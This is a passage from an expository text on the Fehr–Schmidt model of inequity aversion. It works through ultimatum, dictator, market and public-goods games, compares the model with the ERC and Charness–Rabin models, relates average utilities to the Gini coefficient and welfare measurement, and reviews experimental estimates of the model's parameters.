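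Whether a person gives depends on the size of the group. If the richest of n people gives one unit to someone poorer, the gap to the recipient shrinks by two units and the gap to each of the other n − 2 people by one. The average gap falls by n/(n − 1), so giving raises the giver's utility only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n. With four people, the threshold is 0.75, so the person with 8 in the table, whose β is 0.6, keeps everything. With a single partner, the threshold is 0.5, and the same person would share equally.

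### Solving the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the remaining 1 − s; otherwise, neither gets anything. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% were below 20%, and responders often rejected low offers.

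The solution starts with the responder, who moves last. Rejecting gives both players zero, which has a utility of zero. Accepting a share below one half leaves the responder behind by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, so the utility of accepting is

s − α(1 − 2s)

This is at least zero when s(1 + 2α) ≥ α. The responder therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold is 1/4 for α = 0.5, 1/3 for α = 1 and 4/9 for α = 4. If the sum is $10 and α is 1, an offer of $3 gives the responder a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, so the responder rejects it. An offer of $4 gives a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, so the responder accepts it. The threshold stays below one half however large α is, because an equal split involves no inequality. The responder also accepts any offer above one half, because β is below 1 and the utility lost from being ahead is therefore less than the share received.

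The proposer never offers more than half, because a smaller offer of exactly half would be accepted too, with more money for the proposer and no inequality. For offers up to half, the proposer's utility is

1 − s − β(1 − 2s)

Raising s by a small amount costs the proposer that amount but adds 2β times as much to their utility by narrowing the gap. A proposer with β above 1/2 therefore offers half. A proposer with β below 1/2 wants to give as little as possible and, if they know the responder's α, offers α/(1 + 2α), the least the responder will accept.

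Proposers usually don't know it, and have to weigh a larger share for themselves against a higher risk of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt assume that proposers know only how α is distributed among people in general. They chose these distributions to fit the offers and rejections seen in ultimatum experiments:

| α | People | Lowest share accepted | β | People | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 1/3 |
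| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 0.25 | 30% | 4/9 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.6 | 40% | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | | | |

A selfish proposer (β = 0) chooses the offer with the highest expected payoff. Sixty percent of responders accept an offer of 1/4, which gives the proposer an expected 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. Ninety percent accept 1/3, which gives 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. All of them accept 4/9, but that leaves the proposer only 0.56. The selfish proposer therefore offers a third of the money to reduce the risk of rejection, so offers alone are poor evidence of how generous proposers are.

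The model does worse on the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. It predicts that a dictator with β below 1/2 will give nothing and one with β above 1/2 will give half. But in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest dropping the assumption that the penalty for being ahead is proportional to the lead. If each additional dollar of lead adds a larger penalty than the previous one, a dictator may give away some of the money but less than half.

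### Competition and punishment

Fehr and Schmidt built the distribution in the table to fit the ultimatum game, so matching behaviour in that game was easy. They then tested whether the same distribution was consistent with behaviour in other games, a test they call "rather crude".

In one market game, nine proposers make offers to a single responder, who can accept the highest or reject it. Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran it in four countries, and within about six rounds the responder was getting everything. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts this outcome for any permitted α and β. A proposer who loses the auction gets nothing and is behind both the winner and the responder. Bidding low doesn't prevent this, because another proposer will trade with the responder anyway. Until the best offer reaches 100%, a proposer who bids slightly more gets some money and ends up ahead of the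 losing bidders.

Competition between responders has a similar effect. Suppose one proposer makes an offer to several responders, and one of those who accept is picked at random. If at least one responder has α = 0, the proposer can offer zero, and the others gain nothing by refusing because they can't stop the deal. A group of five responders drawn from the assumed distribution has an 83% chance of including such a person. In the one experiment available to Fehr and Schmidt, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero by the final round.

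So a person with a very high α can behave exactly like a selfish one. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that fairness affects a competitive market only if one of the competitors can destroy part of the gains and so bring payoffs closer together. They expect fairness to matter more for wages than for the prices of most goods, because a badly paid worker can put in less effort, while a customer who pays a high price has no similar response.

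In a public-goods game, each of n people can contribute to a common pot, and every unit contributed pays a to each member of the group, where 1/n < a < 1. The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor loses 1 − a. An inequity-averse person may contribute anyway to avoid being ahead of others who do. Reducing this advantage is worth at most β per unit contributed, so anyone with a + β < 1 contributes nothing.

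People with a higher β also stop contributing if too many others free-ride, because they then fall behind. With four players and a = 0.5, one known free rider makes zero contributions the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Under the assumed distribution, all four players have β above 0.5 only 2.6% of the time, so the model predicts almost no cooperation. This fits the 73% of people who contributed nothing in the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, but not the 27% who still contributed.

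Players' beliefs about each other also matter. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person relative of this game, where each player's degree of altruism is known only to that player. If the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, full cooperation and full defection can both be equilibria, even though the payoffs and the players' (correct) beliefs about how altruism is distributed are the same in both cases.

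Cooperation becomes much easier once people can pay to punish each other. Suppose four people have 10 units each, a is 0.4, and it costs 0.2 units to take one unit from someone else. If all four contribute everything, each gets 16. If one person contributes nothing, that person gets 22 and the others get 12. Suppose also that one contributor has α = 4 and the other two don't care about inequality. The contributor with α = 4 can spend 2.5 to take 12.5 from the free rider, which leaves both with 9.5. The punisher then has less than before and less than the other two contributors, but the punisher's utility rises from −1.3 to 2.8. The threat is therefore credible, and a selfish person who foresees it would rather contribute and get 16 than free-ride and get 9.5.

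With these numbers, one person with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can sustain full cooperation. A high α makes people less willing to contribute when they can't punish free riders, but it makes them effective enforcers when they can.

Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of randomly drawn groups contain enough enforcers, assuming that the people with the highest α also have the highest β. In the Fehr and Gächter experiment they rely on, roughly 80% of participants contributed everything in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt call the prediction roughly consistent with the data, but note that there were few observations of this game. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but 61% is not close to 80%, and a different assumption about how α and β are correlated would change the 61% figure.

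### Two rival models

Ockenfels and Bolton's (2000) ERC model (short for equity, reciprocity and competition) also combines a person's own payoff with their relative standing, but it defines relative standing as the person's share of the total. Engelmann and Strobel write the utility function as v(xᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ is i's share. For any given payoff, v is highest when the share is 1/n.

An ERC agent needs to know only its own payoff, the total and the number of people. A worker, for example, could work out their standing from their salary, the company's payroll and its headcount. A Fehr–Schmidt agent also needs to know how the rest of the total is divided among the others. Someone with 4 in a group with a mean of 5 might be in (2, 4, 6, 8) or in (4, 4, 4, 8). Their share is 20% in both, so the two outcomes are equally good for them under ERC. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, their Fehr–Schmidt utility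 is 1.6 in the first group and 2.67 in the second. The utilities differ because Fehr–Schmidt weights a person's total shortfall and total lead separately, and the mean determines only the difference between them.

Because of this simplicity, ERC doesn't explain why real punishers mostly target free riders, as Fehr and Schmidt point out. In the punishment example, a contributor with 12 has less than the mean of 14.5 and can raise their share by punishing anybody, so ERC gives them no reason to punish the free rider rather than a fellow contributor.

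A larger departure comes from Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published in 2002. Their agent doesn't mind inequality as such. It cares about its own payoff, the total and the person who is worst off:

Vᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here γ sets how much the agent cares about the group compared with itself, and δ sets how much of that concern goes to the worst-off person. With two people, a Fehr–Schmidt agent who is behind puts a weight of −α on the other's payoff, so it would like the other to have less. A Charness–Rabin agent always puts a positive weight on the other's payoff, though a smaller one when the other is ahead.

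Suppose the person with 6 in our group of four can choose among three outcomes. Their own payoff is 6 in each.

| Outcome | Average shortfall | Average lead | Own share | Lowest payoff | Total | Chosen under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6, 8) | 0.67 | 2 | 30% | 2 | 20 | Fehr–Schmidt |
| (2, 4, 6, 12) | 2 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 24 | ERC |
| (4, 4, 6, 20) | 4.67 | 1.33 | 18% | 4 | 34 | Charness–Rabin |

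The Fehr–Schmidt agent picks the first outcome because the richest person is only 2 units ahead of it. This holds for any α above zero, since β can't be larger than α. The ERC agent picks the second, in which its share is exactly a quarter. The Charness–Rabin agent picks the third, which has the highest total and the highest minimum. An agent that maximises μ(1 − G) also picks the third, since the values of μ(1 − G) for the three outcomes are 3.75, 4 and 5.4.

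Nobody is worse off in the third outcome than in the first, and two people are better off. A Fehr–Schmidt agent still chooses the first, at no gain in its own payoff, to keep the richest person from getting further ahead. Engelmann and Strobel designed "envy games" with this structure. Across their experiments, the Fehr–Schmidt model predicted choices better than ERC where the two conflicted, but it did very badly when it predicted that people would choose an outcome that was worse for others and better for nobody.

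Charness and Rabin found that many people will give up money to increase inequality if others gain enough from it. When people could choose either 400 for each of two players or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player, about half chose the second option. Neither of the other two models allows this. In another game, a person could choose either 575 for each of three players or 600 for themselves, with 900 and 300 for the other two. The chooser gets a third of the total either way, so an ERC agent would take the 600. Of the 24 people in this game, 54% chose the equal split.

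The Charness–Rabin function cannot explain why people reject positive offers in the ultimatum game. Rejecting a positive offer lowers the responder's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total payoff, so an agent with this utility function never rejects one. Charness and Rabin therefore add a separate motive, under which people care less about those who have behaved badly and may want to hurt them.

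### Outcomes and intentions

All three utility functions above depend only on payoffs, not on why somebody chose them. Dean (2017), in a set of lecture slides titled *Social Preferences*, gives the example of an ultimatum game over $10 in which the proposer cannot offer more than $2. A responder who would refuse $2 from a proposer who was free to offer $5 might well accept it in this game, because the proposer has been as generous as the rules allow. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the responder makes the same decision in both cases because the payoffs are the same.

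The economist Matthew Rabin had published a model in 1993 that can separate the two cases. To score the kindness of an action, the model takes what the other person gets, subtracts the midpoint between the most and the least they could have got (leaving out wasteful options), and divides the result by the full range of their possible payoffs. A player's utility is their own payoff plus the product of the two players' kindness scores. Two negative scores have a positive product, so answering unkindness with unkindness can raise a player's utility.

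Suppose a proposer divides a sum of 1 and could have offered all of it to a responder expected to accept anything. The midpoint of the possible offers is 0.5, so an offer of 0.2 has a kindness of −0.3. Rejecting it has a kindness of −1 and gives the responder a utility of 0.3, while accepting gives 0.2, so the responder rejects. If 0.2 had been the highest possible offer, it would not have been unkind, and the responder would have accepted.

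Experiments suggest that both outcomes and intentions matter. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a study by Blount in which a random device made the offers in some ultimatum games. Some responders still rejected unequal offers, but responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. Charness and Rabin had 36 people choose between getting 200 while another player got 800 and both getting nothing. The other player had made no choice that could cause offence. The model predicts that anyone with α above 1/3 would choose nothing for both. That is 70% of the population in Fehr and Schmidt's table, but none of the 36 people chose it. Even when the other player had first turned down 500 for each of them, only 9% chose it. The lack of provocation therefore can't fully explain the result, and these participants seem to have been less inclined to reject than those in ordinary ultimatum games.

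Fehr and Schmidt reply that people mostly infer intentions from how equal the resulting payoffs are. Someone who wants to punish a stingy offer behaves much like someone who dislikes being behind, so α can represent either motive or both. They accept that α may then be lower when a random device makes the offer, but they expect it to stay the same across games in which people make deliberate choices.

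That is a reasonable defence of the model for the games it was meant to explain, but it limits how we can interpret α. If α partly measures resentment, a value estimated from rejected offers may overstate how much a person minds inequality that nobody caused. Modelling intentions directly also has drawbacks. Rabin's version covers only two players and requires each to have beliefs about what the other could have done and what the other expected.

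### Does inequity aversion pay?

It isn't obvious why a preference that leads people to turn down money would survive. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) studies this question using a game in which two players simultaneously demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The population consists of selfish players and fair-minded ones, whose utility is their payoff minus a quarter of the gap between the two players. This is the Fehr–Schmidt function with α = β = 0.25. Each player has a random partner for 50 rounds, starts with random expectations, and learns from the partner's past demands without knowing the partner's type. Players choose according to their utility, but the number of their offspring depends on the units they collect. In simulations, the average totals were:

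| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more against both types. They therefore take over the population from any starting share above zero, as long as types with higher payoffs grow faster. In simulations with 200 players, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs.

One reason is that a fair-minded player strongly dislikes settling for 2.5 and does so only if almost certain that the partner will demand 7.5. As a result, unequal divisions in mixed pairs usually favoured the fair-minded player (7% of all pairs, against 2% that favoured the selfish player). Fair-minded pairs also agreed faster than selfish pairs, after about 3 rounds on average instead of 6, and wasted less through incompatible demands.

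The advantage is small and almost vanishes if the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6. Torsell also cautions that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion might be a disadvantage in other games. The model also omits selfish players who always demand half. If Torsell's penalty is raised to the full gap between the players, fair-minded players almost always demand 5, but a selfish player who always demanded 5 would earn just as much. The results therefore show that insisting on equal shares can be advantageous, whatever the player's reason for doing so.

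The same ambiguity affects the ultimatum game. Torsell describes work by Nowak, Page and Sigmund in which fair behaviour evolves because proposers know how responders acted in the past. They make larger offers to responders who reject small ones. A responder who cares only about money could therefore refuse 30% today to get 50% tomorrow. If nobody would find out, this responder would accept the 30%, while a Fehr–Schmidt responder with α = 1 would still refuse it.

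A person who refuses low offers may also be unwilling to make generous ones. Someone with α = 4 and β = 0 rejects any offer below 4/9 of the total but gives nothing as a dictator. The model permits this combination, and an observer who saw only the rejections might mistake it for a commitment to fairness. By contrast, someone with β above 1/2 shares equally even when the partner cannot retaliate.

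A real dislike of having less than others can be useful in bargaining because it makes the threat to refuse credible. But proposers respond to it only if they know about it. In an early model by Güth and Yaari, fairness preferences spread because players can see each other's type. Huck and Oechssler later showed that in a simplified ultimatum game, these preferences can spread even if players know only how common each type is. In 2023, Kim and Lee found that in a different bargaining game, inequity aversion evolves when types are visible but not when players are uncertain about them.

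Fehr and Schmidt's table shows that when proposers can't tell responders' types apart, the benefits of inequity aversion can go to responders who don't have it. Selfish proposers offer everyone a third, because most responders would reject a much lower offer. Responders with α = 0 accept that third, while those with α = 4 reject it and get nothing.

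## How Fehr–Schmidt utilities add up to the Gini coefficient

If everyone in a group has the same α and β, the group's average Fehr–Schmidt utility depends only on the mean payoff, G and the number of people, even though no agent has to calculate G. Schmidt and Wichardt (2018) derive this result in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index* to connect individuals' dislike of inequality with a social welfare function.

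Consider any two people with different payoffs. The person behind loses α/(n − 1) times the gap between them, and the person ahead loses β/(n − 1) times the same gap, so the gap costs the group (α + β)/(n − 1) times its size. Counting each pair once, all the gaps in the group sum to μn²G. Dividing the total loss by n gives

average utility = μ − (α + β) × μn²G / [n(n − 1)] = μ[1 − (α + β)G × n/(n − 1)]

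For (2, 4, 6, 8) the six gaps sum to 20, so the average utility is 5 − (α + β) × 20/12, or 5 − 1.667(α + β). The formula on the right also gives 1.667, as 5 × 0.25 × 4/3. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 the average is 2.33, which matches the average of the four people's utilities of −2, 1.6, 4.13 and 5.6.

The product G × n/(n − 1) equals G′, the Gini coefficient calculated without pairing anyone with themselves, so the average utility is μ(1 − κG′), where κ = α + β. In a large group, G and G′ are almost equal, so when α + β = 1 the average utility is close to Sen's function, μ(1 − G). Schmidt and Wichardt present their derivation as the theoretical foundation that Sen's proposal lacked.

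Only the sum of α and β affects average utility, because every gap that puts one person behind puts another ahead. A group with α = 1.2 and β = 0 has the same average utility as one with α = β = 0.6. Schmidt and Wichardt call this "arguably an artefact" of their simple utility function. That function is also why the average contains the Gini coefficient G. If the penalties grew with the square of each gap, the average would contain the variance instead.

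The result also requires everyone to have the same weights. Suppose one of the four people has α = 4 and β = 0.6 and the others don't care about inequality. If that person's payoff is 2, they lose 16 units of utility and the group's average utility is 1. If their payoff is 8, they lose 2.4 and the average is 4.4. The group's four payoffs, and therefore G, are the same in both cases.

Schmidt and Wichardt justify equal weights with an argument from the economist John Harsanyi. People who don't yet know which position they will have in society give each position a probability of 1/n, and Harsanyi held that their preferences would converge. Convergence is an especially strong assumption for this model, because Fehr and Schmidt explain much of the behaviour in their games by differences between people.

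Finally, everyone has to compare themselves with everyone else. If the people with 2 and 4 compare themselves only with each other, and so do the people with 6 and 8, the average utility is 5 − (α + β). If the pairs are 2 with 8 and 4 with 6, it is 5 − 2(α + β). Fehr and Schmidt consider the reference group an empirical question, and assume that in a laboratory it is the people playing the game.

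### When the richest person gains

Collecting the terms for each payoff gives the i-th poorest person a weight of

(1/n)[1 + (α + β)(n + 1 − 2i)/(n − 1)]

The poorest person's weight is (1 + α + β)/n and the richest person's is (1 − α − β)/n. The average therefore violates the Pareto principle when α + β exceeds 1, the same threshold as for any κ applied to G′. Schmidt and Wichardt give the richest person's weight but don't discuss what happens when it is negative.

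With α = 1 and β = 0.6, raising the richest person's payoff from 8 to 9 increases their utility by only 0.4, because they are now further ahead. Each of the other three falls further behind and loses a third of a unit of utility. Total utility drops by 0.6 and average utility by 0.15.

In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to ultimatum games, α averages 0.85 and β averages 0.315. These sum to 1.165, so the richest person's weight is −0.165/n. Both parameters vary between people, but the calculation still holds on average if they are unrelated to payoffs. An extra unit for the richest person then adds an average of 1 − 0.315 = 0.685 to their own utility and takes an average of 0.85 from everyone else's combined utility.

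This violation depends on the 10% of people with α = 4, who account for almost half of the average α. If they had α = 2 instead, the sum would be 0.965 and the richest person's weight would be positive. In the ultimatum game, a responder with α = 4 refuses offers below 44%, and one with α = 2 refuses offers below 40%. The sign of the weight therefore depends on whether a tenth of the population would refuse offers between 40% and 44%, and Fehr and Schmidt's estimates are too rough to determine this.

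The violation is also only in terms of payoffs. Nobody's payoff falls when the richest person gains, but the other three people's utilities fall. A planner who wants to maximise total utility can reply that these three losses outweigh the one person's gain. That reply works only if the planner should count this kind of loss.

### Gaps between other people

A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and each person belongs to 99 of them, or 2%. A Fehr–Schmidt agent cares only about the payoff gaps in its own 99 pairs, which is why Fehr and Schmidt call its inequity aversion "self-centered". An agent that maximises its own payoff minus λG, where G is the Gini coefficient, gives equal weight to the gaps in all 4,950 pairs.

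If the person with 6 gives one unit to the person with 2, the payoffs change from (2, 4, 6, 8) to (3, 4, 5, 8) and the Gini coefficient G falls from 0.25 to 0.20. An agent with 8 that subtracts λG from its payoff gains 0.05λ in utility, while a Fehr–Schmidt agent in the same position is indifferent.

The gap between the giver and the recipient affects the group's average utility only through their two utilities. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the transfer raises the average from 2.33 to 2.87. The recipient's utility rises by 2.33 and the giver's falls by 0.73. The utility of the person with a payoff of 4 rises by 0.53 although their payoff hasn't changed, because the giver's payoff above and the recipient's below have both moved closer to theirs.

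*The Gini Coefficient and Personal Inequality Measurement* (Davies, 2016) explains G in terms of each person's deprivation and advantage. Davies defines a person's deprivation as their total shortfall divided by n, and their advantage as their total lead divided by n. A weighted average of the two, divided by the mean payoff, is that person's inequality index. The average of everyone's index is G for any choice of weights, as long as everyone has the same weights. In a large population, the weights can vary between people if the variation is unrelated to income.

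A person's index does not change when money is transferred among people who are all richer, or all poorer, than that person. It therefore violates the principle that a Pigou–Dalton transfer reduces inequality, but the average of the indices satisfies it. Apart from the giver's and recipient's own indices, a transfer changes only those of the people ranked between them, so its effect on G depends on how many places separate the two and not on how poor the recipient is.

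Because a Fehr–Schmidt utility ignores the gaps between other people, it also takes less information to work out than G. According to Davies, someone who knows their own income needs only the fractions of the population above and below them and the average incomes of those two groups. Davies thinks people might be able to guess these well enough. For example, the person with 6 can work out their Fehr–Schmidt utility from knowing that one person above them has 8 and that two people below them have 3 on average. They can't work out G from this, because G is 0.25 if those two have 2 and 4 but 0.225 if they have 3 each.

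An average of personal views can conflict with what most people think. Davies describes an economy in which workers move from a traditional sector to a modern one, where incomes are about 8.5 times as high. If deprivation and advantage count equally, people in the traditional sector see inequality rise throughout the move, because more and more others are ahead of them, while people in the modern sector see it fall. G starts to fall once a quarter of the population has moved, but most people still see inequality rising until half have moved. Davies warns that a government relying on G might relax its efforts too early.

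### Small pies and large pies

Because the penalty in xᵢ − λG doesn't grow with the payoffs, an agent with this utility function behaves oddly in the ultimatum game.

If a proposer offers a share s, no larger than one half, of a pie of size P, the Gini coefficient for the two players is 1/2 − s. The size of the pie cancels out. Suppose the responder assigns a utility of zero to rejecting. Accepting is then at least as good if

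sP − λ(1/2 − s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ λ / [2(P + λ)]

With λ = 2, the smallest share this responder accepts is 1/3 of a pie of 1 but about 1% of a pie of 100. The smallest amount they accept never exceeds λ/2, which is one unit here, however large the pie. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with α = 1 requires at least 1/3 of either pie.

Fehr and Schmidt report that people still reject low offers when the stakes are fairly high, which supports a penalty for inequality that grows with the amount being divided. But their model can't be right at every scale. A responder with α = 1 would turn down $300,000 out of $1 million, and it is hard to believe that many people would do that.

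Multiplying G by the mean removes the difference in scale. For two people, μG is a quarter of the gap, so an agent that maximises xᵢ − κμG with κ = 4 demands 1/3 of any pie. This agent minds being ahead as much as being behind, like a Fehr–Schmidt agent with α = β = 1, but Fehr and Schmidt exclude a β that high as implausible.

Rejection is also a problem for an agent that uses G by itself, because both players get nothing and the formula divides zero by zero. The threshold above assumes that G is 0 in this case, since two people with nothing are equal. However, G is 0.5 for (0, 0.001), and it stays at 0.5 however small the second payoff becomes. If a designer also used 0.5 for (0, 0), rejecting would have a utility of −λ/2, no offer would be worse than that, and the responder would never have a reason to punish an unfair offer. The Fehr–Schmidt function and xᵢ − κμG don't need a convention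 for (0, 0), because they depend on the gap between the payoffs, which is zero.

### Deprivation, stress and rank

Yitzhaki derived μ(1 − G) from individual feelings in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient* (1979), almost forty years before Schmidt and Wichardt, who don't cite the paper. Yitzhaki starts from the sociologist W. G. Runciman's theory that people feel more deprived of something when more members of their reference group have it.

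Yitzhaki applies this to each unit of income separately. The person with 4 lacks a fifth and a sixth unit, which two of the four people have, and a seventh and an eighth, which one of the four has. Their deprivation is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. Satisfaction is the same sum over the units they do have. Everyone has the first two units and three of the four people have the next two, so their satisfaction is 1 + 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3.5.

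| Payoff | Deprivation | Satisfaction | Payoff minus deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Average: 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Average deprivation is μG and average satisfaction is μ(1 − G). The last column, payoff minus deprivation, is not in Yitzhaki's paper. It is a Fehr–Schmidt utility with α = 0.75 and β = 0, and it has the same average as satisfaction. If the richest person's payoff rises from 8 to 12, the satisfaction of the other three stays the same, but their payoff minus deprivation falls by 1 each. Both averages rise to 4. So a planner who maximises μ(1 − G) could be adding up the utilities of people who resent the richest person's gain or of people who don't mind it.

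Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, wants a function that can count such a gain as a loss. Stark finds it "worrisome" that under μ(1 − G) any increase in the top income improves welfare, although it makes incomes less equal. The alternative sets total income against "income-based stress", which is the sum of everyone's shortfalls divided by n:

(1 − θ) × total income − θ × stress

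Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much a population minds the stress. With two people, a gain for the richer one lowers the function's value if θ is above 2/3. Stark suggests estimating θ from a survey that asks how much the poorer person would have to gain to make up for a given gain by the richer one. If the answer is a third of that gain, θ is 0.8.

The function μ(1 − κG) can be adjusted to a population's preferences in this way, although Stark thinks that no function with G as an input can be. Stark's claim does hold for Sen's function. Stress equals total income times G, so Stark's own function ranks outcomes exactly as μ(1 − κG) does with κ = θ/(1 − θ). A θ of 2/3 corresponds to κ = 2, the Pareto threshold for a group of two. In effect, Stark argues for letting κ exceed that threshold when people mind inequality enough.

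Stark's second function does differ, because it replaces total income and stress with their logarithms. Its value therefore grows without limit as stress approaches zero. For any θ above zero, an agent with this function would prefer four payoffs of about 0.01, if they were close enough to equal, to (2, 4, 6, 8). Stark also infers from the function that a richer society has more room for gains at the top, because the θ at which such gains become harmful rises with the top income. But in a two-person society, doubling both incomes leaves this threshold unchanged. The extra room comes from inequality rather than wealth, since the threshold rises only when the richer person gains relative to the poorer one.

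Rohde (2010), in *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion*, works on the individual function instead of the total, and identifies conditions on a person's preferences that correspond exactly to the Fehr–Schmidt model. Rohde also points out that the model is a special case of rank-dependent utility, David Schmeidler's theory of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, the weight on a possible result of a gamble depends on how it ranks among the other possible results. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people take the place of possible results. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the person with 6 has a utility of

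0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.933 × 6 − 0.333 × 8 = 4.13

The weights add up to 1 and change only when this person overtakes someone or is overtaken. Averaging the weights of all four people gives 0.65, 0.38, 0.12 and −0.15 from poorest to richest. These averages fall in equal steps, as they must in a function based on G, whereas an individual's weights peak at their own payoff.

### Counting inequality twice

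Suppose a planner averages people's Fehr–Schmidt utilities and then subtracts a penalty of κμG. The total weight on μG is κ + (α + β)n/(n − 1). For four people with α + β = 0.6 and a planner with κ = 1, this is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Because 1.8 is above 4/3, the richest person's weight is negative, though neither penalty alone would make it so.

Computing G over the utilities instead of the payoffs has a larger effect. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the utilities are −2, 1.6, 4.13 and 5.6. Their Gini coefficient is 0.68, and Sen's function gives 0.75, compared with 3.75 for the payoffs. Inequality already makes the mean utility 2.33, below the mean payoff of 5. It also lowers the poorest person's utility the most, which widens the gaps, and Sen's function then subtracts a further penalty for the wider gaps.

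Whether to add a penalty depends on why the planner objects to inequality. If the planner objects only because people dislike it, people's utilities already include that objection and κ should be zero. A planner who thinks inequality is unjust even if nobody minds it has a separate reason to penalise it, and would do so even among people with α = β = 0. But κ is hard for this planner to set. If it comes from a survey of how much people would sacrifice for a more equal society, the answers may partly reflect how much respondents mind being behind or ahead themselves, which the planner would then count twice.

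Another question is whether envy, the dislike of being behind that α measures, should count at all. Without it, average utility is μ(1 − βG′), which always respects the Pareto principle because β is below 1. With the average α and β from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, leaving out envy cuts the weight on G′ from 1.165 to 0.315, so envy accounts for 73% of the original penalty.

The case for counting α is that people who mind being behind are worse off, and a planner who maximises utility has no obvious reason to ignore one source of unhappiness. α may also partly reflect resentment at unfair treatment, not just envy. But a planner who counts α may block a gain that takes nothing from anyone, simply because others would resent it. The planner will also favour whoever most resents being behind. If the poorest of the four people has α = 4 and the other three don't care about inequality, giving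 the poorest one more unit adds 5 to total utility, compared with 1 if the poorest didn't care either.

Using G doesn't settle whether to count envy. Davies imagines one society where people resent those better off and don't care about the poor, and another where everyone has learned to care about the "less fortunate" and not to envy anybody. The average of people's personal indices is G in both societies. A planner who excludes envy can therefore still use G, but has to base the weight on β alone.

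Including the β term can also lead to double counting. If people dislike being ahead because they care about those who have less, a poor person's payoff enters the total once through their own utility and again through the utility of everyone above them.

Some people enjoy being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt's restriction on β rules out. Davies notes that when people compare themselves with a narrow group, such as their co-workers, they tend to dislike being behind but like being ahead. If everyone has α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, then α + β is zero and the average utility equals the mean payoff, however unequal the payoffs are. A planner who adds up these utilities is therefore indifferent to inequality, even though everyone in the group cares about the gaps.

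## What experiments show about people's aversion to inequality

A gain for the richest person raises a group's average Fehr–Schmidt utility if α + β is below 1 and lowers it if α + β is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β to fit a few ultimatum experiments. Other researchers have since estimated α and β in dozens of samples. They have also tested whether people who seem averse to inequality care about something else, such as helping the worst-off or punishing unkindness.

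### Measuring α and β

The usual way to measure α is to ask ultimatum responders for the smallest share s they would accept. A Fehr–Schmidt responder who is indifferent between accepting s and rejecting it has

α = s/(1 − 2s)

A minimum share of 20% gives an α of 0.33, 30% gives 0.75, 40% gives 2 and 45% gives 4.5. Because α rises so steeply as the minimum share approaches one half, a few responders who demand nearly half can greatly raise the average. The method also cannot detect people who are glad when someone ahead of them gains. Their α is negative, but they accept any offer, so the experimenter records a zero.

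An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below one half, since the model predicts that a dictator gives either half or nothing. Experimenters therefore use modified dictator games. For example, a person might choose between keeping 20 units while a partner gets nothing, or both getting x units, with x rising from 0 to 20. Keeping the 20 units has a utility of 20 − 20β, so someone who switches to the equal payoff when x reaches 14 has a β of 0.3.

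Structural estimation uses many choices at different prices instead of a single switching point. The researcher finds the α and β that make the observed choices most probable, allowing for some mistakes, and either value can be negative. The researcher can fit one pair of values to everyone, one to each person, or one to each of a few types. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found three types, with α at −0.16 for 41% of people, −0.07 for 47% and 0.44 for the remaining 12%. The average α of −0.04 doesn't show that a minority has a fairly strong dislike of being behind.

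### What the estimates add up to

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. The weighted average is 0.467 for α (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.331 for β (0.27 to 0.40). These sum to about 0.80, which is below 1, so at these values a gain for the richest person still raises average utility. Fehr and Schmidt's average β of 0.315 is close to the meta-analysis average, but their average α of 0.85 is almost twice as large.

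Some of Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions on the weights fit the estimates poorly. Of the 145 estimates of α, the weight on being behind, 57 are zero or negative. The weight on being ahead, β, is at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 cases where a study estimates both, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind always hurts at least as much as being ahead.

Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the positive averages. Imprecise estimates with a large negative α are missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. But when Nunnari and Pozzi correct for this, the average α drops only to 0.34 and the average β rises to 0.40.

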